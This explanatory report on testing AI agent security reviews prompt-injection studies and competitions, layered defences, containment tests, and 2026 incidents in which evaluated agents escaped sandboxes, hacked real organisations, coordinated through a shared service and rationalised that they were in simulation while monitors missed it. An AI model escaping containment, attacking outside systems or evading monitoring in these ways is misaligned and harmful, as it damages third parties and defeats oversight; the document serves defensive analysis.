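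Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defence responds and keeps revising, with plenty of computing power. The defences included adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on past attacks, using a separate detector, and relying on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

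| Target | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested by CAISI | 11% | 81% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

These attackers were stronger than most that a retailer will face. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Their attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 percent with it, so keeping the design secret helped a little. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. A retailer worried about a fraudster who would spend only an afternoon on an attack could reasonably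 keep its email filter, but it shouldn't count on the filter against someone willing to spend a month.

### What two public competitions found

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute let the public attack agents between 8 March and 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules on every kind of task they targeted.

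Attacks that arrived in outside material, such as a document or a log file, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. Agents that read strangers' emails, such as the refund agent, are exposed to attacks in outside material.

The organisers reported an overall success rate of 12.7 percent per user session. The rate per attempt was only about 3.4 percent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), because one session can contain many attempts. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who compares one vendor's rate per session with another's rate per attempt will draw the wrong conclusion.

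*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 newer models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn in each conversation and couldn't build on the agent's reply.

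In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and gave no sign of it in about 53 percent of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5 percent. The same arithmetic suggests that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment matters when a user might otherwise notice the problem and undo it. The higher figures are more relevant to the retailer, because its money is gone whether or not the agent mentions the refund.

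A model's robustness to attacks had little to do with its capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that comparing models' robustness can therefore help organisations choose one, since general test scores don't show which models resist attacks.

### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic publishes attack rates with and without its added safeguards. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 separates the results by setting, such as coding or browsing, and that other developers' reports don't. The table shows the July 2026 results for the next model, Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking on. Most come from Anthropic's system card, and the browser result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Probes" are software that inspects what a tool returns before the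 model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction.

| Test | Safeguards on | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,130 fixed attacks from Gray Swan | None added | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Coding, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | None added | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios |
| The same | Probes | 0.18% of attempts, in 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | None added | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
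| The same | Probes | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
| Web browsing, 129 environments | Probes and a filter on tool calls | None |

The security company Aviatrix specifies that the browser result was for "auto mode", Anthropic's name for the probes and filter combined. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without these two safeguards can't claim the result of zero for its product.

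These are large improvements. In coding without added safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 7.03 percent of attempts under the same conditions. But in the coding test, Anthropic attacked the new models with a program that had practised on earlier ones, whereas CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 percent came from attacks written for the model under test. The success rate of coding attacks on Opus 5 may well rise once attackers have practised on it, and in July Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty that would let them do so.

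Rankings also depend on the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more robust than its sister models, Terra and Luna, in Anthropic's test but less robust in OpenAI's own. Anthropic used Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks and found that they succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0 percent of cases for Sol, 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna. It tested the public versions of these models, which may include some safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI tested attacks through outside content and found rates of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna.

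A vendor could truthfully quote very different attack success rates for the same model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts in the public competition, where many participants were presumably beginners. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7 percent success rate for single attempts using "very strong" attacks.

### Why layers need testing together

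Suppose an attack on the refund agent has to get past three layers, and each layer misses 10 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1 in 1,000 attacks gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If 5 percent of attacks defeat all three layers, each layer can still have a miss rate of 10 percent, made up of this 5 percent plus about one in nineteen of the remaining attacks. But about 50 in 1,000 attacks now get through. A tester who attacks each layer separately would measure 10 percent in both cases and could not tell that one agent lets through about fifty times as many attacks as the other.

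If the email filter and the agent both depend on language models, they may well misread the same text and fail together. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and reran them against the other models. The attacks worked 44 to 81 percent of the time. A retailer that adds a second company's model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through several detectors combined.

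Anthropic argues that its two added layers fail independently because the probes inspect inputs and the filter inspects outputs. An attack has to get past both, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent, since a request that looks like routine work could pass both. To support the claim, Anthropic would need to show how often the filter stops attacks that the probes missed.

The published figures show that a safeguard's effect depends on the rest of the system, so a result measured in one product can't be applied to every other. With extended thinking on, probes cut the success rate of attacks in coding by 70 percent for Opus 4.8 but by only 9 percent for Claude Mythos 5. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, probes cut the rate by 28 percent. The Mythos figure is imprecise because it rests on fewer than 40 successful attacks in each condition, but the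 differences for Opus 4.8 rest on hundreds.

The retailer can use a test copy of the agent to measure how much the layers' misses overlap. Every layer judges every attack, even one that an earlier layer has already blocked, and the retailer counts the attacks that all of them miss. This works only for a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive tester then has to attack the complete agent, because people who know about the three layers will look for something that gets past all three.

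Layers of safeguards help more when they work in different ways. Ordinary code enforces the refund limit, so the limit can fail for reasons that don't affect the filter, such as a payment route that skips the check. The same attack is therefore unlikely to get past both.

### What a clean result supports

If testers run n independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is called the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. When n is large, this chance equals 5 percent at a p of about 3/n, and at any higher rate it is below 5 percent.

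Zero successful attacks in 100 runs thus supports a success rate below 3 percent, and zero successes in 5,000 runs supports a rate below 0.06 percent. Even at 0.06 percent, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 45 percent chance of getting at least one through. The zero successes in 129 browser environments support a rate below about 2.3 percent, provided the environments are a fair sample of the sites that agents visit.

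Counting attempts instead of scenarios can make the upper bound on the attack success rate look much lower than it should be. When Opus 5 operated a computer without added safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5 percent. If Anthropic had happened to leave that scenario out, the result would have been zero successes in 2,600 attempts, with an apparent upper bound of 0.12 percent. The attempts came in blocks of 200 on the same task, so they weren't independent samples of everything the agent might do.

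Repeated attempts show the same clustering. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success on every task. The attacks evidently worked easily on some tasks and kept failing on others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately, because an average hides these differences. An agent that can't easily be made to send a harmless email may still readily download and run a malicious program.

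The bound also covers only attacks like those in the sample. A thousand runs in which existing attacks failed provide almost no evidence about whether a new attack will succeed, as the 2 and 96 percent figures for MetaSecAlign illustrate.

Finally, testers need a reliable way to tell when an attack has succeeded. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automated judges, which are often language models, can be fooled. For the refund agent, a tester should count payments in the payment provider's records, because the agent's summary could leave out the refund the tester is looking for.

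### Testing containment

An organisation can also assume that an attack on the model has worked and test what happens next. In a containment test, the tester takes the model's place in a test copy of the system and uses the agent's own credentials to send commands directly to the tools. This shows how much damage the surrounding controls allow.

| Control | What the tester tries | Where the result shows |
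|---|---|---|
| Limit of 500 euros | Larger payments, by every route the credentials open | Payment records |
| Daily cap, once the retailer has one | Permitted refunds until the total passes the cap | Payment records |
| Read-only access | A change to an order | Order database |
| Sandbox | Connections to systems that are not on the permitted list | Network log |
| Stop button | More payments after an employee has pressed it | Payment records and a stopwatch |

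This test doesn't require skill at deceiving language models, and its result doesn't depend on how the model happens to behave in a given run. It also remains valid when the model is replaced, as long as the tools and permissions stay the same. However, it can't detect a harmful action that the agent is allowed to take, such as an unjustified refund of 450 euros. Human testers also try only the routes they think of, so for agents that can write and run code, a second round should use a capable model instructed to escape.

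Containment becomes harder to test when other organisations' agents are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers of deployment by how much governance the interacting agents share. The right-hand column applies the tiers to testing.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the retailer could test |
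|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The whole system, including every agent in it |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Its own agent, and the others as far as the rules allow |
| Open environment | No central authority | Its own agent against simulated strangers |

If customers start sending their own AI agents to claim refunds, the retailer will be in an open environment, where it can't inspect those agents or switch them off. It can run a counterparty test, in which testers build customer agents that lie about a delivery, file the same claim a thousand times or change their story halfway through. The testers then check the payment records to see what the retailer's agent gave away. The test plan should specify how many customer agents run at once, because one may be harmless while five hundred could overwhelm the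 employees who approve large refunds.

Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can address, and they list multi-agent evaluation among the methods still missing. A retailer whose agent passes its own counterparty test knows how that agent treats the counterparties its testers invented, but real customers' agents may behave differently.

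### Objections to relying on attack tests

Cost is the most practical objection. A small shop can't offer 171,800 dollars in prizes or spend weeks adapting attacks to one product. But it doesn't have to repeat the research on the underlying model, since developers and governments can spread that cost over thousands of users. The 2025 competition paid less than 3 dollars in prizes per successful attack, although the organisers had other costs. The shop still has to test its own configuration. At an assumed 1,000 euros a day, a five-day week with a competent tester would cost as much as ten wrongly paid refunds of 500 euros.

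Results also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the attacks of spring 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Newer results can be hard to compare with older ones. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had never succeeded, yet attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03 percent of attempts. The increase may reflect a weaker model or better attacks.

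An organisation can rerun its old attacks on every new version of an agent to see whether known weaknesses have come back, and add new attacks to see whether newer methods get past the safeguards. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are one way to force organisations to update their attacks. Controls in ordinary code need retesting less often, mainly after the code or the permissions change.

The objection about skill is harder to answer. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part in that contest, whereas a retailer will hire one or two testers. Skill also varies widely between testers. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each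 came from a single participant, so the models would have looked safer if those four people had not taken part.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that developers decide this project by project. Nasr and colleagues argue that experiments can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

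This is a strong argument against treating a clean test as a guarantee, but not against testing. For most organisations, the alternative is a document that describes the control, which is weaker evidence that the control works. The retailer can also check the tester by secretly planting a few weaknesses in the test copy beforehand, some harder to find than others, such as a second payment route with no limit. If the tester finds only the easiest one, the retailer should hire another tester before relying on the rest of the report.

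## The 2026 breaches from AI test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Both developers had believed the agents could not reach the internet. In a third case, which became public in August, the UK's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access on purpose.

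| Tester | Isolation it relied on | Had anyone checked it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sandbox without direct internet access | Yes, according to OpenAI | The boundary failed under pressure from capable agents |
| Anthropic | A contractor's test environment without internet access | Not carefully | The environment had a live internet connection that nobody knew about |
| AI Security Institute | None, because the test included internet access | Not applicable | Agents used the access for actions outside their task |

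### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products drove most of the activity. To escape the sandbox, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a software service they could reach from inside. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tasks.

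OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Outsiders can't tell from that claim who tested it, for how long, or whether the testers tried to break out or only checked that it worked.

The agents had strong reasons to look for a way out of the test environment. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the discussion.

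OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the shared service and passed on what they had found. A tester who put a single agent in the sandbox for an afternoon would have learned little about what many agents could do together.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs of trouble. The time to detection depends on which one starts the clock:

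| Event | Date | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the shared service | 26 May | 54 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents' activity | 27 June | 22 |
| Agents regain internet access after a repair | 8 July | 11 |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 8 |

In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. In June, responders traced the monitoring tool's alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff wrongly advised that the run did not have to stop.

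After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside websites through it failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. About 35 hours after the failed attempts, another attempt succeeded, so those failures were not proof that the repair had worked.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model powered the agent. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

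Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Outsiders have had limited opportunity to examine why. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the run continue and the 19 July alert.

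### Would monitoring have stopped the agents?

OpenAI already had monitors that read the chains of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. A replay of the incident therefore resembles a test on attacks the defenders have already seen. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, which nobody did in June.

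OpenAI's new rules deal with both problems. They require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

To contain agents, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider computing cluster. If one set of controls fails, the other should still block the agent. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack these boundaries. Some of this work was unfinished when OpenAI published the report in August.

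### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its contractor Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI developers, provided a test environment with a live connection. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access.

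Neither company had carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests, so both assumed an isolation that did not exist. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine would probably have exposed the mistake.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

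No alarm alerted Anthropic to these incidents. It began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found all three among 141,006 test runs. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the activity either.

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because the original search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. The wider search found no other case of similar severity.

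### When the model's judgement is the last barrier

The environment was open and the usual safeguards were off, so little except the model's own judgement could stop an attack. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. The model may have stopped the first time by luck, and a reviewer who saw only that run would have overestimated its restraint.

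Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It later revised that view because Mythos 5 had repeatedly explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 percent of the time, which is still far too often to rely on a model's restraint instead of containment.

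Anthropic also replayed the three main incidents through its safeguards:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions during a run | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Auto-mode filters from Anthropic's products | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

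The last monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated, so it added no protection in that case. A network log would have been more useful, since it records connections to outside addresses regardless of the model's reasoning.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its initial agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This scope is much wider than the week of events that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine.

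### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI had a similar problem in a separate test with Irregular. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI's model was told that the test environment had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target's name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site.

SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to one issue in one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's July disclosure describes three different fictional scenarios. The two accounts could be consistent if the scenarios shared the same faulty setup. In either case, several tests could fail for the same reason. A developer that hires a contractor gets outside expertise but also depends on how carefully the contractor configures its systems.

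Irregular fixed the fault, notified those affected and has since described work on documenting its setups and revalidating its environments. SC Media argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether their tests used a faulty configuration. To make that possible, the contractor would have to record the exact setup used for each run, much as software teams record what they release.

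TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the likely total above 80 by his own tally.

### Internet access by design

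In the AI Security Institute's case, the testers gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, the agents used this access, rather than a failure of isolation, to act against real systems and people outside their task.

An escape test would not have prevented this, because the agents had permission to go online. The testers needed to limit which sites the agents could reach and what they could do there, and to have someone watching who could stop a run. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. It also reassessed its evaluation design, and resumed most of the evaluations around early October.

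### Measuring the delay

Time to detection is a useful measure of monitoring because an agent can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. But published delays often measure other things. TechRadar cites three:

| Incident | What the delay measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | From the action to its detection | 72 days |
| OpenAI's agents breached an Australian system | From the breach to OpenAI's notice to Australia | 84 days |
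| Google's Gemini was involved in a breach in May | From the breach to Google's confirmation | About four months |

Only the 72-day figure measures how long an incident went undetected. The other two figures also include any time the companies spent investigating or deciding what to disclose, so they don't show that Anthropic's monitoring was faster than Google's.

For an audit, a developer should record at least four timestamps: when the agent first broke a rule, when a system or person noticed, when somebody stopped the agent, and when the victim was told. OpenAI's June alert shows why noticing and stopping need separate entries. When the victim was told also matters, because a company can't change stolen passwords until it knows an agent has them.

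### Which new rules require a test?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the most specific testing practices. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that configuration before each evaluation. The tester should then have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

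Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. It wants testers to instruct the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, but it doesn't prevent access.

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, covers tests in which agents can run code or use networks and credentials. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its key actions include analysing how agents could misuse their access, limiting permissions and testing emergency shutdown, but they do not include an attempt to escape the test environment.

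| Response | Boundary it specifies | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new security plan | Separate sandbox and network controls | Regular automated attacks on the boundaries, still under development in August |
| Anthropic's practices for partners | A hardened sandbox with no internet access by default | A configuration check before every evaluation and an escape attempt by the model |
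| AI Security Institute's changes | Tighter controls on internet access | No escape test among its three announced commitments |
| Australia's key actions | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | A test of emergency shutdown |

In mid-October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also published practices for responding to such incidents. TechRadar's author objects that the agencies' list of layers to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act. Records of how these are used would help a company whose systems an outside agent has entered, because the company can't read the agent's reasoning.

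A configuration check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but it would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's service. A long enough escape test might have found them. Suppose an agent finds a way out in one run in 10,000. A test of 100 runs would miss it about 99 percent of the time, whereas an evaluation of 140,000 runs would produce about 14 escapes. Escape tests should also let several agents work at once, since OpenAI's agents built on one another's discoveries.

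### What the breaches say about ordinary agents

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for ordinary agents from these incidents. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004 percent, but these tests instructed models to attack something and ran them without the cyber safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold on ExploitGym, although this is its own early result on one kind of task.

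The number of known incidents also depends on which companies look for them. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because it searched again, and a company that never reviews its logs may have had incidents it doesn't know about and so can't disclose.

The refund agent has no instruction to hack anyone, so it is probably much less likely to carry out such an attack. But the only evidence that its sandbox works is a configuration file, and Anthropic's case shows that beliefs about configuration can be unreliable. The retailer should include the sandbox in its containment test before release.
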